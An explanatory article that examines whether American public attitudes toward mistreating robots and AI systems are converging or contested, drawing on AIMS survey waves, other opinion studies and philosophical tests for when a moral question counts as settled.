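# Are public attitudes toward the mistreatment of robots converging or contested?

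## What counts as mistreating a robot, and what convergence would mean

Robot mistreatment means treating a robot or AI system in a way that would be abuse if done to a person or an animal, such as hitting it, destroying it, insulting it, or deleting it against its stated wish. Researchers have run experiments on such acts since the 2000s, and a repeated national survey has asked Americans for their views on them since 2021. People clearly disagree about whether the acts are wrong. It is harder to tell whether they disagree less than they used to, partly because the record is short and "converging" can mean several things that need not happen together.

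In a livestream that spread widely in January 2025, the streamer Kai Cenat and two friends pushed, kicked and pinned down a Unitree G1, a $70,000 humanoid robot that Cenat had bought. Daily Dot reported that many people on X thought the three had gone too far, while others defended the stunt as entertainment. The critics objected for different reasons. One granted that robots have no feelings but was "deeply skeptical of people who delight in having something to abuse", while another worried that a robot with built-in AI would remember the trauma. There was a similar argument ten years earlier, when the robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video of its staff kicking Spot, a four-legged robot, to show how well it kept its balance. CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015) quoted a viewer who knew that Spot was not sentient but still expected to feel "a twinge of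 guilt" after kicking it.

Comment sections are a poor record of public opinion. Tolj, Neef and Bruno (2026), in *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction*, collected 103,413 YouTube comments on videos of people abusing robots, including the Cenat clip, and had six programs, some of them language models, label each comment positive, neutral or negative. All six agreed on only 27% of the comments. Among those, negative comments clearly dominated, and many expressed pity ("stop bullying"). But the instructions for three of the programs counted both sympathy for the robot and the idea that robots will one day take revenge as negative, so a count of negative comments can mix people who pity the robot with people who fear it. Two human readers who labelled 900 of the comments agreed on only 76% of them.

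Commenters are also self-selected, and most of the public has apparently never seen what they are arguing about. The Cenat clip alone drew more than 18 million views, but *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that, of 1,099 US adults surveyed in late 2024, 13% said they had seen robot abuse in a gif or other visual media and 4% said they had witnessed it directly.

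### Acts and targets

The videos mostly show physical damage, which can extend to destruction. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed 201 people one of three clips of robot abuse. In one, a person breaks the legs off a spider-shaped robot, one at a time. Other acts leave the machine intact. Insults are common. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) cites earlier studies in which verbal abuse made up from 10% to more than 40% of people's comments to artificial agents. In the experiment reported in *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (2017), an actor planted in a group task rolled his eyes at a robot and called it stupid, but never touched it. Deception can also qualify, such as promising a chatbot a reward that does not exist, but only some lies would count,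 since people lie to one another daily without anyone calling it abuse.

Deletion and reprogramming have no everyday human counterpart. An owner can delete a chatbot, or reprogram it to pursue different goals, without physically damaging anything. The nearest comparisons are killing and forced brain surgery, but they are loose because a deleted program may survive as a copy. Yang and colleagues define robot abuse as actions by users that resemble human-on-human aggression. This definition fits kicks and taunts well but deletion poorly, which is a reason to prefer the wider definition.

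Calling an act mistreatment in this sense does not mean calling it wrong. Someone who sees no harm in smashing a robot dog can still recognise that smashing a real dog would be abuse. The definition also applies regardless of purpose, so it covers both an engineer who kicks Spot to test its balance and a streamer who kicks a robot for laughs. Tolj and colleagues point out that viewers may well judge the two differently, so a survey question has to make clear which kind of act it is about.

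The targets of mistreatment vary as much as the acts. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, asked 1,232 US adults how much moral concern they should show for eleven kinds of machine or program. These included factory robots, cleaning robots, animal-like and human-like companion robots, video game characters, personal assistants and exact digital copies of human brains. Concern varied by target, and the brain copies were among those that received more.

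The type of robot and the type of mistreatment limit each other (a chatbot can't be kicked, for example), and a study can easily confuse their effects. Yang and colleagues found more anger among people who watched a two-legged robot or a humanoid being mistreated than among those who watched a spider robot. But the spider lost its legs while the other two were kicked and shoved, so the difference could come from the act as well as from the robot's shape. The comparison by shape is also unclear because the paper calls one robot humanoid in its methods and four-legged in its results.

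### Wrong, illegal, or against the robot's rights

When asked whether it is all right to kick a robot, some people will say that the act is wrong, some that it should be illegal, and some that the robot has a right not to be kicked. A person can easily hold one of these views without the others. One participant in the same experiment thought it "wasteful and disrespectful to destroy property", which makes the act wrong but gives the robot no rights. Another thought "property law" already gave robots all the protection they needed. Views ranged from one person who wanted criminal action against the abuser to another who asked whether anyone would protect a toaster.

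The law already forbids kicking somebody else's robot, much as it forbids kicking somebody else's car. The legal question is harder when the person kicking the robot owns it, as in the Cenat livestream.

People who share a reaction to robot abuse can still disagree about legal protection. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report on what appear to be the same 201 participants (the numbers, ages and clips match). They examined 68 who gave relatively more weight to loyalty, authority and purity than the rest of the sample and who had watched the abuse of one of the two more humanlike robots. Discomfort was common in this group, and people called the clips painful to watch. Yet roughly 40% supported some form of legal protection for robots and 60% opposed it.

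AIMS measures these judgements with separate questions. One statement reads "Physically damaging sentient robots/AIs without their consent is wrong"; others concern support for welfare standards and for legal rights. Agreement varies a good deal between questions, even within one wave. In 2021, 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, while 59% supported welfare standards to protect them. Any estimate of the share of Americans who care about robots therefore depends on which question a researcher uses.

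Talk of robot rights raises the question of whether a robot is a moral patient, meaning something that people can wrong in its own right, whatever the effect on its owner or on onlookers. People can condemn an act without believing that its target is a moral patient. According to Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (2023), Kant did not think that animals mattered morally in themselves, but he feared that people who abused them would develop "cruel habits" and go on to treat other people badly. Someone can hold the same view about robots.

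Sentience is the capacity to have good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering, and is usually proposed as what makes something a moral patient. A person's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests that person thinks count morally. It can leave out a being that suffers or include one that feels nothing, so a robot's place in someone's moral circle doesn't show whether the robot is sentient.

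Most of the AIMS questions about mistreatment concern *sentient* robots and AIs. In November 2026, only about 17% of Americans thought that any current AI was sentient, according to Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). A respondent can therefore condemn damaging a sentient robot and laugh at the Cenat clip without contradicting herself.

### The AIMS survey

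The main source on change over time is AIMS. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit think tank whose stated aim is research "to build a better future for all sentient life", began the survey in 2021 to set a baseline and track opinion. That aim gives the institute a stake in the answers, though it preregisters its work and publishes its data and analysis code. The five main waves put a set of 86 questions to a new sample of US adults each time: 1,232 people in November and December 2021, 1,169 between April and June 2023, 1,099 in late 2024, 1,151 in November 2025 and 1,344 in November 2026, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. AIMS is therefore a repeated cross-section rather than a panel, which would go back to the same people, although *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) describes it as longitudinal. It can show that public opinion has moved but not which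 people changed their minds. The survey gives respondents the definition of sentience used above, except that it calls the experiences "positive and negative" rather than good and bad. Most of the moral questions use a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral midpoint and a separate "no opinion" option.

The published results depend partly on how researchers treat "no opinion" answers. On the 2021 questions about how people should treat sentient AIs, an average of 17% chose "no opinion", and Pauketat and colleagues exclude these people when reporting percentages. They found that 48% agreed that sentient robots and AIs deserve a place in the moral circle; if "no opinion" ran at the average rate on that question, the figure is about 40% of everyone they asked. The survey also didn't define "moral circle" for respondents, so some answers may reflect confusion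 about the phrase. When the researchers combine several questions into an index, they instead place "no opinion" at the midpoint of the scale. This keeps everyone in the sample, but it also tends to make the public's views look closer together than the views of people who hold opinions.

### Level, dispersion and group gap

The level is the share of a public that condemns an act at one time, or the average answer where people respond on a scale. Dispersion is how much individual answers differ from one another. A group gap is the difference in level between two groups, such as parties, generations or countries. A trend is a change in any of these over time, and the three can move in different directions. Convergence is a fall over time in dispersion or in group gaps, whether opinion moves toward condemning an act or toward accepting it.

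The level of condemnation alone does not show whether attitudes are converging. Suppose that 40% of a public say it is wrong to kick a robot dog, and that ten years later only 20% say so. If a share *p* condemns the act, the chance that two people picked at random disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*), since either one could be the person who condemns it. That chance falls from 48% to 32% over the ten years, so agreement has grown even though condemnation has halved, because the public has converged on acceptance.

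Had the share gone from 40% to 60% instead, attitudes would have shifted substantially without converging, because the chance of disagreement would have been 48% at both dates. Disagreement is highest when the public splits evenly, so it rises as the share moves toward 50% and falls as it moves away. In AIMS, the share who think sentient AIs deserve respect fell from 75% to 64% between 2021 and 2026, which increased disagreement on this measure from about 38% to 46%.

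Groups complicate the picture further. Split the invented public into equal halves, younger and older, and the same overall drop to 20% can happen in very different ways:

| | Younger who condemn | Older who condemn | Level | Chance that two people disagree | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First date | 50% | 30% | 40% | 48% | 20 points |
| Ten years later, version A | 22% | 18% | 20% | 32% | 4 points |
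| Ten years later, version B | 35% | 5% | 20% | 32% | 30 points |

In version A, the public has converged on both measures, with less dispersion and a smaller gap between generations. In version B, dispersion has fallen by just as much, but the generations have moved further apart. Reporting "convergence" without naming the measure will therefore mislead some readers.

The level determines the dispersion for a yes-or-no question, as the formula shows, but not for a six-point scale. If half the public answers 3 and half answers 4, the average is 3.5 and the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 0.5. If half answers 1 and half answers 6, the average is still 3.5, but the standard deviation is 2.5. Because the average can be the same whether the public is lukewarm or sharply divided, a test of convergence needs the whole distribution of answers at each date.

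A moral question can be both converging and contested, even after a clear fall in dispersion. It stays contested as long as large, lasting parts of the public, or of those who have studied it, give opposed answers. In the invented example, one person in five still condemns the act at the later date, and two randomly chosen people disagree nearly a third of the time.

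## How to tell a contested moral question from an agreed one

No standard cut-off separates contested moral questions from agreed ones. When one person in five dissents, some readers will call the question contested and others will call it nearly settled. Philosophers of education have argued about where to draw the line because teachers must decide which questions to present as open, so that students make up their own minds, and which to present as settled, with an answer that students should come to accept. A poll has a different purpose from a lesson, so some of these philosophers' objections matter less here.

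### Tests from the classroom

On the behavioural test, a question is controversial if a fair number of people disagree about it. Robert Dearden, a philosopher of education, rejected this test in 1981. He noted that children argue about capital cities and spellings even though the answers are well known. He also thought the test would lead people to confuse what is true with what some group regards as true. Anders and Shudak (2016), in *Criteria for Controversy*, quote his complaint that if a counter-opinion were enough, "then even the shape of the Earth becomes at once controversial". In 2008, Michael Hand agreed that dispute is not enough, since people dispute many questions that have satisfactory answers. He added that some open questions cause little dispute because they are too remote from people's concerns.

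The worry about relativism hardly applies to a study of opinion, because a pollster can report that a tenth of the public believes something without implying that the tenth might be right. Hand's point about remote questions matters more. Few Americans have seen robot abuse, even on video, so a lack of public argument about it could mean that few people have thought about it. The behavioural test also needs a threshold for how many people must disagree, because a few people will deny almost any claim.

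Dearden instead proposed the epistemic test, which counts a question as controversial if people can hold opposed views on it without being unreasonable. Hand defends this test by arguing that if education exists to make people think rationally, teachers should encourage a belief only when the evidence for it is good enough. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, explains that under the test, teachers should teach what we know to be true as true, correct what we know to be false, and present the live possibilities in between without pushing any of them. He thinks two of Hand's main arguments fail, and he keeps the test only for "momentous" propositions, where a false belief does serious damage. Hand (2025), in *Revisited*, still defends the test.

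The epistemic test can't detect convergence, whatever its merits in a classroom. Someone who thinks that smashing a robot wrongs it and someone who compares it to smashing a toaster can both give respectable reasons. Those reasons would be just as respectable if 95% of the public held the second view, so the question would still count as controversial under this test however far opinion moved. The test also needs someone to judge which views are reasonable, and no one has much authority on the moral standing of robots.

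Under the political test, a moral question is controversial if the public values of a liberal democratic state don't imply an answer to it. Slavery is settled on this test because equality rules it out. Respect for property likewise rules out kicking somebody else's robot, but it is much less clear that any public value settles whether a person may kick his own.

Hand objects that the distinction between public and private values exists to limit what the state may enforce, whereas a teacher only gives advice. He also sees little philosophical merit in promoting whatever moral outlook a society currently favours. Anders and Shudak illustrate the problem with divorce, which was once unacceptable under public values, later became an open question and is now acceptable. In a similar spirit, some liberals would narrow the epistemic test to what politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson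 (2023) replies in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that this position either has absurd consequences or undermines itself.

Anders and Shudak propose that a question is controversial if it is prevalent in students' lives and the relevant experts disagree about it. This test at least specifies whose disagreement counts, but people will differ over who the relevant experts are. For robot mistreatment, they could be roboticists, philosophers of mind, lawyers or people who study animal welfare. Expert and public opinion can also differ widely. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, roughly 45% favoured a vegetarian or vegan diet, while about one American in twenty follows one. Eating meat is therefore contested among philosophers but close to agreed among the public. A study of public attitudes should report expert disagreement separately rather than let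 it affect the conclusion about whether the public agrees.

### Questions that tip

Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who studied how American high-school teachers handle political issues, describe some issues as "in the tip", meaning that they are moving from open to settled or back again (summarised in Jordan, 2021, *Engaging controversy in the classroom*). Their example in 2015 was same-sex marriage. They classed women's suffrage as settled, and the question of whether shops should be able to sell raw milk as open.

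Hess and McAvoy do not count a question as contested just because some people disagree about it, since every view has a few dissenters. They look at whether the issue has traction in public life, for instance on ballots, in courts, in party platforms or in legislatures, and they use reasonableness as a check. In an interview with Kappan, a magazine for educators, Hess defined a settled question as one with "broad-based agreement that a particular decision is well-warranted". That definition combines a fact about opinion with a judgement about the merits, and the two can conflict. On climate change, for example, the evidence is settled but one American party has long resisted it. Jordan thinks a question stays politically open as long as enough people disagree to win an election.

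Political attention to a question is a good sign that it matters to people, but a poor measure of how divided they are. The public could split evenly on whether owners may abuse their own robots without any candidate mentioning it. An organised minority can also keep an issue on ballots long after most people have come to agree on it.

The marriage example also shows that majority opinion can change on a legal question without changing on the related moral one. In *The Importance of Public Meaning for Political Persuasion*, Woodly disputes the common account that the public came to approve of same-sex relationships before the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling. In General Social Survey data that she dates to that year, 56% of respondents supported same-sex couples' right to marry, but 51% still called sex between people of the same sex wrong at least some of the time. A shift toward agreement also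 does not always continue. In Gallup's May 2025 poll, 68% of Americans supported same-sex marriage, but Republican support had fallen to 41% from 55% a few years earlier.

The media historian Daniel Hallin similarly sorted political views into three spheres in his 1986 book on news coverage of the Vietnam War. Journalists treat views in the sphere of consensus as shared values and feel free to endorse them. They quote both sides and try to be neutral on views in the sphere of legitimate controversy. They ignore views in the sphere of deviance or present them as unacceptable. Researchers can code articles by sphere because the text shows whether coverage is balanced. Daily Dot, for instance, reported both the critics and the defenders of Kai Cenat's livestream, as a news outlet would for a legitimate controversy.

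Hallin's spheres describe what journalists and the officials they quote treat as arguable, rather than how the public is divided. A view that a third of the public holds can fall in the sphere of deviance if no prominent person defends it. An entertainment story can quote both sides just because readers enjoy a quarrel.

### Facts, values and shared verdicts

Two people who disagree about whether it is wrong to kick a robot may share the same moral principles and disagree only about whether the robot can suffer. Dearden distinguished four kinds of controversy, all of which apply to robots. People may lack the evidence to settle a question, such as whether a given machine feels anything. They may agree on what matters but weigh it differently, as when one person puts an owner's freedom above a small chance of suffering and another does the reverse. They may disagree about what is relevant,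 such as whether a robot's humanlike face should make any difference. Or they may start from different worldviews, such as a religious belief that only creatures with souls can be wronged. Dearden suggested that each kind is harder to resolve than the one before it.

The AIMS questions about *sentient* robots avoid part of this problem by stipulating that the robots are sentient. A respondent who accepts that premise but disagrees that damaging such a robot is wrong must have some reason other than its lack of feelings. But the answers are weak evidence of how people judge today's machines, since most Americans don't think any of them are sentient. To find out what kind of disagreement there is, a researcher needs to ask both whether the machine can suffer and what people owe it if it can. If people agree about what they would owe it but disagree about whether it can suffer, evidence could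 still bring them together. That could take a very long time, because scientists have no accepted test for sentience in machines.

People who agree on a moral question can differ in their reasons as much as people who disagree. In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for cases where people accept the same outcome without sharing a theory of why it is right. His examples include protecting endangered species, which some people support for the sake of human welfare and others because they think nature has value in itself. Sunstein saw this as a strength because judges and citizens can settle a case without first agreeing on philosophy. People who condemn robot abuse often agree in this way. One person objects to waste, another worries that the abuser will turn on people or animals next, and a third pities the robot, but all three can answer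 "wrong" on a survey.

People who reach the same verdict for different reasons still agree, and a survey should count them as agreeing. But their agreement may be fragile, because their reasons support different verdicts once the case changes. Someone who objects only to waste, for example, has no complaint about an owner who insults a robot without damaging it.

Sunstein also observed that people can agree on an abstract principle but disagree about how to apply it. For example, they may all believe that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Researchers who asked only whether people should treat robots decently would probably find wide agreement, but they would learn little about whether people object to kicking or deleting one.

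### A divided public and an undecided one

When a public splits evenly on a question, it may contain two firm camps, or it may consist mostly of people who have no settled view and answer because an interviewer asked. The question is fully contested only in the first case. The political scientist Philip Converse raised this problem in 1964, after analysing interviews that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On some questions, so many of them switched sides and back again that he thought a large share were answering almost at random.

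This is a problem for research on robots, because random answers can look like a lasting controversy. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, a repeated cross-section would find the public evenly split in every wave, while a panel would show that individuals kept changing their answers. Researchers can't run that check with AIMS, so they have to rely on weaker signs of random answering, such as a large share of "no opinion" answers or a big swing in the results when the wording changes slightly. Wording has less effect on people with firm views.

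Leaving out "no opinion" answers can make a majority look larger. In the 2021 AIMS survey, 75% of those who gave an opinion agreed with the question about respect for sentient AIs. If "no opinion" answers to that question ran at their average rate, about 62% of all respondents agreed, 21% disagreed and 17% gave no opinion. The public would then lean clearly toward agreement, with many people undecided.

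### How Gallup, OpenAI and Anthropic sort moral questions

Each May, the polling company Gallup asks Americans whether they personally find each practice on a list morally acceptable or morally wrong, regardless of whether it should be legal. It ranks the practices by the share who find them acceptable. The ends of the list are stable. About nine in ten Americans accept birth control, and about as many condemn extramarital affairs. Gallup has usually identified divisive issues by how close the two shares were. In 2011 it named doctor-assisted suicide as the issue that divided Americans most, because 45% found it acceptable and 48% wrong.

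That method is simple and makes years easy to compare, but it uses only the national total. If 90% of one party and 50% of the other accept a practice, and the parties are equal in size, the public accepts it by 70% to 30%. On a ranked list, that looks like a fairly comfortable majority, even though one party is evenly split.

AI companies face the teacher's problem on a larger scale, since their models answer moral questions from millions of people. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec, and it prefers to keep them out of most moral disputes. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* describes a section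 of the February 2025 version, headed "Assume an objective point of view", in which OpenAI asked the assistant to present the significant views fairly when a topic has several.

Some moral questions are settled, however. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains "red-line principles" that forbid using its models to facilitate genocide, torture or forced labour. These principles govern what a model helps with rather than what it says when asked whether torture is wrong, but a company would be unlikely to have written them if it thought the answer was open. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update to the document on August 18, 2026, whose main changes concern teenagers' relationships with the assistant, false premises in users' questions and candour about what a model can do. None of the listed changes is about moral disagreement.

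Anthropic is more explicit about when its Claude models should be neutral. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus", which is close to the behavioural test. But they also describe controversial subjects as ones on which "reasonable people disagree", which is closer to the epistemic test. Claude would have to treat a question differently under these two criteria if nearly everyone agreed on it but a dissenter could still make a reasonable case.

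Askell and Carlsmith prohibit Claude from a short list of actions without exception, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, partly because the harms are "at odds with widely accepted values". They treat ethics in general as an open field of inquiry. They are unsure whether Claude has moral status, so they leave open whether a person can wrong it.

Neither company states how much agreement amounts to consensus. That may be sensible for a model that has to use judgement anyway, but a researcher comparing 2021 with 2026 needs a rule fixed before she sees the results.

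### A working rule

A moral question counts as agreed here when about three quarters of everyone surveyed take the same side, in every major group, under several wordings, at two or more dates. It is contested when the smaller side keeps at least about a quarter of the public, or of a major group, from one survey date to the next. Other questions are unsettled, usually because many people have no opinion or because the answers depend on the wording. The rule adds conditions to the behavioural test to account for fringe views, hidden group divisions, weak opinions and questions on which opinion is shifting from one side to the other.

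The rule classifies the two versions of the invented robot-dog example differently. In version A, at least 78% of each generation came to accept the act, so the question would count as agreed if the result were the same with other wordings and at another date. In version B, 35% of younger people still condemned the act, so the question is contested even though the national figure is the same as in version A.

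Any threshold is partly a convention, but 75% is more practical than 60% or 90%. A 60% majority is too easy to overturn. In the 2021 AIMS survey, agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect was 16 points higher than support for welfare standards to protect them, although both questions measure concern for the same beings. A drop of that size would leave a 75% majority at 59%, but it would turn a 60% majority into a 44% minority. A 90% threshold is too strict to be useful, because very little on Gallup's list apart from birth control and affairs comes near it, and almost every moral question would count as contested.

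If 75% of the public takes one side of a question and 25% the other, two people picked at random disagree 37.5% of the time, compared with 50% when the public splits evenly. Readers who think that is too much disagreement to call a question agreed can set a threshold higher than 75%, provided they apply it to every question.

The other conditions catch cases that a single percentage would miss. A national figure of 75% could come from half the public agreeing unanimously and the other half splitting evenly. If every group has to reach 75%, no two groups can be more than 25 points apart. A second date is needed because opinion can shift. Someone with only the first wave of AIMS might have considered the question about respect close to settled, but agreement fell by 11 points between 2021 and 2026.

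The threshold is "about" three quarters because surveys are imprecise. For a group of 400 people, the margin of error around 75% is roughly four points, so a group at 73% is not clearly below the threshold.

Cruelty to animals counts as a largely agreed question. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 32% of Americans wanted animals to have the same rights as people, and 62% thought animals deserve some protection from harm and exploitation but that people may still use them. Only 3% thought animals need little protection. Altogether, 94% favoured protection, nearly the same total as in 2003 and 2008.

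Overall support is so high that most people in any large group must also favour protection. If 6% of the public did not favour it, and they all belonged to a group that made up a quarter of the public, they would be 24% of that group, leaving 76% in favour. Smaller groups would need separate figures.

The reservation is that all three polls asked the same question, which was about protection rather than cruelty. The latest poll is also more than ten years old. The law gives some independent support. Every state treats serious cruelty to animals as a felony, and Congress passed a federal ban on some of the worst acts in 2019 without recorded opposition. But the agreement on the principle does not extend to all of its applications. When Gallup asked about medical testing on animals in 2017, 51% found it morally acceptable and 44% found it wrong.

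Abortion counts as contested at every step. In May 2025, Gallup found that 49% of Americans considered it morally acceptable and 40% morally wrong. There is a larger majority on the law, but still no agreement. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 63% wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases, including 85% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic but only 41% of Republicans and people who lean Republican. The moral split has also lasted. In Gallup's annual polls from 2001 to 2025, neither "acceptable" nor "wrong" ever reached 60%.

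## Which acts and which robots to ask about

Under the working rule, a question counts as agreed only if the majority holds across several wordings, and majorities on questions about robots often don't. The share of Americans who object can shift by 30 percentage points depending on what the person does to the robot, and by another 10 to 20 depending on whether the question describes the robot as sentient.

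### Adding the word "sentient"

In 2023 the Sentience Institute put nearly identical statements to two separate samples of US adults. The statements in the main AIMS wave were about "sentient robots/AIs". *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports on a one-off supplement with 1,099 adults, which left out the word "sentient". The percentages below count only people who gave an opinion.

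| Statement | Agree, "robots/AIs" | Agree, "sentient robots/AIs" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing them is wrong | 60.7% | about 76% | about 15 points |
| Physically damaging them without their consent is wrong | 46.2% | 65.1% | 18.9 points |
| Reprogramming them without their consent is wrong | 29.7% | 45.2% | 15.5 points |
| They should have legal rights | 26.8% | 37.7% | 10.9 points |

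Most people with an opinion did not agree that physically damaging "robots/AIs" is wrong, but nearly two thirds agreed that damaging sentient ones is wrong.

The choice of act mattered even more than the wording. Agreement was about 31 points lower for reprogramming than for torture under either wording, roughly twice the increase from adding the word "sentient". The comparison between acts is also more reliable than the one between wordings, because each survey asked the same sample about all three acts.

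The effect of "sentient" is less certain, because the two surveys differed in other ways. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since two samples of this size would rarely differ by more than four or five points. But the main wave had a clear moral framing, while the supplement was mostly about risk and safety, and its questions about the treatment of AIs came after questions about topics such as human extinction. Respondents who saw AI as more threatening also tended to care less about how people treat it. If thinking about extinction makes people less sympathetic to machines, the order of the questions produced part of the gap. To find out how much, a researcher would have to randomly assign the two wordings within one survey.

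The plain wording also isn't limited to today's machines. The supplement defined robots/AIs broadly enough to include virtual copies of human brains and machines that do not exist yet, so someone who objected to damaging "robots/AIs" may have been picturing a copied brain.

The statements also carry assumptions. Torture normally means making something suffer, so a person could agree that torturing robots is wrong while thinking that nobody could do it. "Without their consent" likewise suggests that the machine can consent. In the supplement, torture and physical damage differ by 14.5 points, and it is impossible to say how much of that gap comes from the difference between the acts and how much from the choice of verb.

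### Why people accept both courtesy and deletion

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, covered many more acts. They recruited 589 US adults through Prolific, an online platform that supplies participants for research, and asked them to rate uses and treatments of AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. Twenty of the 100 items concerned how people treat an AI, including these:

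| Treatment | Average acceptability |
|---|---|
| Thanking an AI assistant and being courteous to it | 6.01 |
| Apologising to an AI for confusing instructions | 5.25 |
| An organisation shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing | 5.24 |
| Deleting an AI companion that expresses feelings and asks not to be "killed" | 4.75 |
| A business requiring staff to treat AI as courteously as human colleagues | 4.45 |
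| Lying to an AI assistant about one's preferences to get different recommendations | 3.89 |
| A workplace treating an AI with human-like intelligence as property to discard at will | 3.65 |
| Trying to "break" an AI with impossible requests | 3.16 |
| Habitually insulting a voice assistant | 2.82 |
| Forcing a personal AI to do what its programming refuses | 2.64 |
| A company feeding an AI false data so that it gives biased results | 1.50 |

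The lowest score, for a company deliberately biasing its AI system, is a poor measure of concern for AI because the obvious victims are the people who rely on the system's results. A respondent could condemn the act without considering the system itself. The same goes for forcing an AI beyond its safety limits, which averaged 1.61 and which 93% of raters called risky. Insults and deletion are better measures because the system is the most obvious thing they could hurt.

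Eriksson and colleagues call it a paradox that people favour courtesy toward AI but accept ending an AI that asks to continue. They suggest that people extend good manners to AI while still regarding it as a tool that humans control. That may well be right, but the two answers conflict less than they seem to. Thanking a machine can be acceptable even if nobody owes it thanks. Respondents gave much less support to the idea that courtesy is a duty, and requiring it of employees scored 4.45, not far above neutral. Even someone who thought people owe a machine politeness could consistently think they don't owe it continued existence.

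The questions about ending an AI also don't specify whether it is sentient. One AI claims to be conscious and the other expresses feelings, so a respondent can accept both acts because she doesn't believe either machine. To learn whether people would accept deleting an AI that really could suffer, a researcher would have to tell respondents that the AI can suffer.

There is also little evidence that the same individuals hold both views, because the averages behind the paradox come largely from different people. Each participant rated only 12 items, all drawn from either a list of 50 personal situations or a list of 50 organisational ones. Thanking an assistant was on the personal list and shutting down the AI that claims consciousness was on the organisational list, so nobody rated both. Thanking an assistant and deleting the companion were both on the personal list, but if half the sample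 got that list, only about 16 people would have rated both.

It is harder to explain why participants found insulting Siri less acceptable than shutting down an AI companion that asks to be spared. Participants also ticked whether each act was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. Eriksson and colleagues used the shares who ticked each quality to predict acceptability, and their equation accounts for 87% of the variation between the average scores of the 20 treatments. But it predicts this contrast poorly. With the published shares, the equation gives about 4.3 for shutting down the AI and 3.9 for the insults, while the actual scores were 5.24 and 2.82. The five qualities therefore explain about 0.4 of a gap of 2.4 points. Perhaps people think that habitual rudeness reflects badly on the person, or that humans must always be able to switch a machine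 off, but neither idea was among the five qualities.

Small differences between these scores mean little. Each item got about 70 ratings, so if the answers had a standard deviation of about 1.8, each average has a margin of error of roughly 0.4. The gap between shutdown and insults is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the gap between shutting down the organisation's AI and deleting the companion. Even with an average of 4.75, a sizeable minority may have found the deletion unacceptable.

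Wording may also matter. Respondents accepted "shutting down" an AI that claims consciousness but leaned against treating a human-like one as property to be "bought, sold, or discarded at will", though both acts can end with the machine switched off permanently. The descriptions differ in several ways, but "at will" suggests a careless owner, and some respondents may have been objecting to the owner's carelessness.

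The exact levels are somewhat uncertain because of where the sample came from. In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues found that attitudes to AI differed substantially between a Prolific sample and their nationally representative one, even though the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex.

### Which machines people think it is worse to harm

People do not treat AIs as one category. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 kinds of AI and 12 other entities. They thought AIs had little capacity for experience but rated them higher as moral patients, and their ratings varied from one AI to another. An average for "robots/AIs" therefore depends on which machines respondents have in mind.

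A humanoid robot may have a face, a voice and a body, and any of these could be the reason people object to harming it, so comparing a few familiar machines doesn't show which feature matters. A conjoint experiment, a method researchers use mostly in marketing, can separate the features. The researcher describes machines as random combinations of features, asks people to choose between them, and estimates how much each feature changes their choices.

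In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) report an experiment with 1,163 US participants from Prolific. Each participant saw descriptions of 13 pairs of "artificial beings", 30,238 descriptions in all, and chose which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. The experiment covered 11 features, but each participant saw only seven, to keep the task manageable. Most features had three levels: "not at all", "somewhat" and "to a great extent". For example, a participant might choose between a cooperative machine with no body that shows no emotion and an uncooperative one with a human-like body that shows a lot.

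A computer set the levels at random, so the beings that expressed emotion were on average no more intelligent, cooperative or humanlike than those that did not. If people chose the expressive beings more often, the expression of emotion must be the reason. The result for each feature is a difference in percentage points, averaged over all combinations of the other features.

Moral judgement had the largest effect. Participants chose a being that acted on judgements of right and wrong "to a great extent" 23.7 points more often than one that did not do so at all. Expressing emotions added 22.1 points, a statistically indistinguishable effect. Recognising emotions added 18.4 points and cooperating with humans added 17.6. Compared with no body, a human-like body added 15.9 points and a robot-like body added only 6.6.

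The other features had smaller effects. Trying to avoid damage added 12.2 points, command of human language 11.3, autonomy 10.6 and complex programming 9.1. High rather than moderate intelligence added 8.4, but that figure is not comparable with the rest because the experiment included no unintelligent beings. People also chose machines built for companionship 8 to 12 points more often than those built for business, entertainment or scientific experiments.

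Avoiding damage ranks surprisingly low, given that it looks more like a sign of pain than moral judgement does. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as a threat and reserve most of their concern for those that show good intentions. That would explain why cooperation and moral judgement ranked so high, but Ladak and colleagues did not test this explanation in the experiment.

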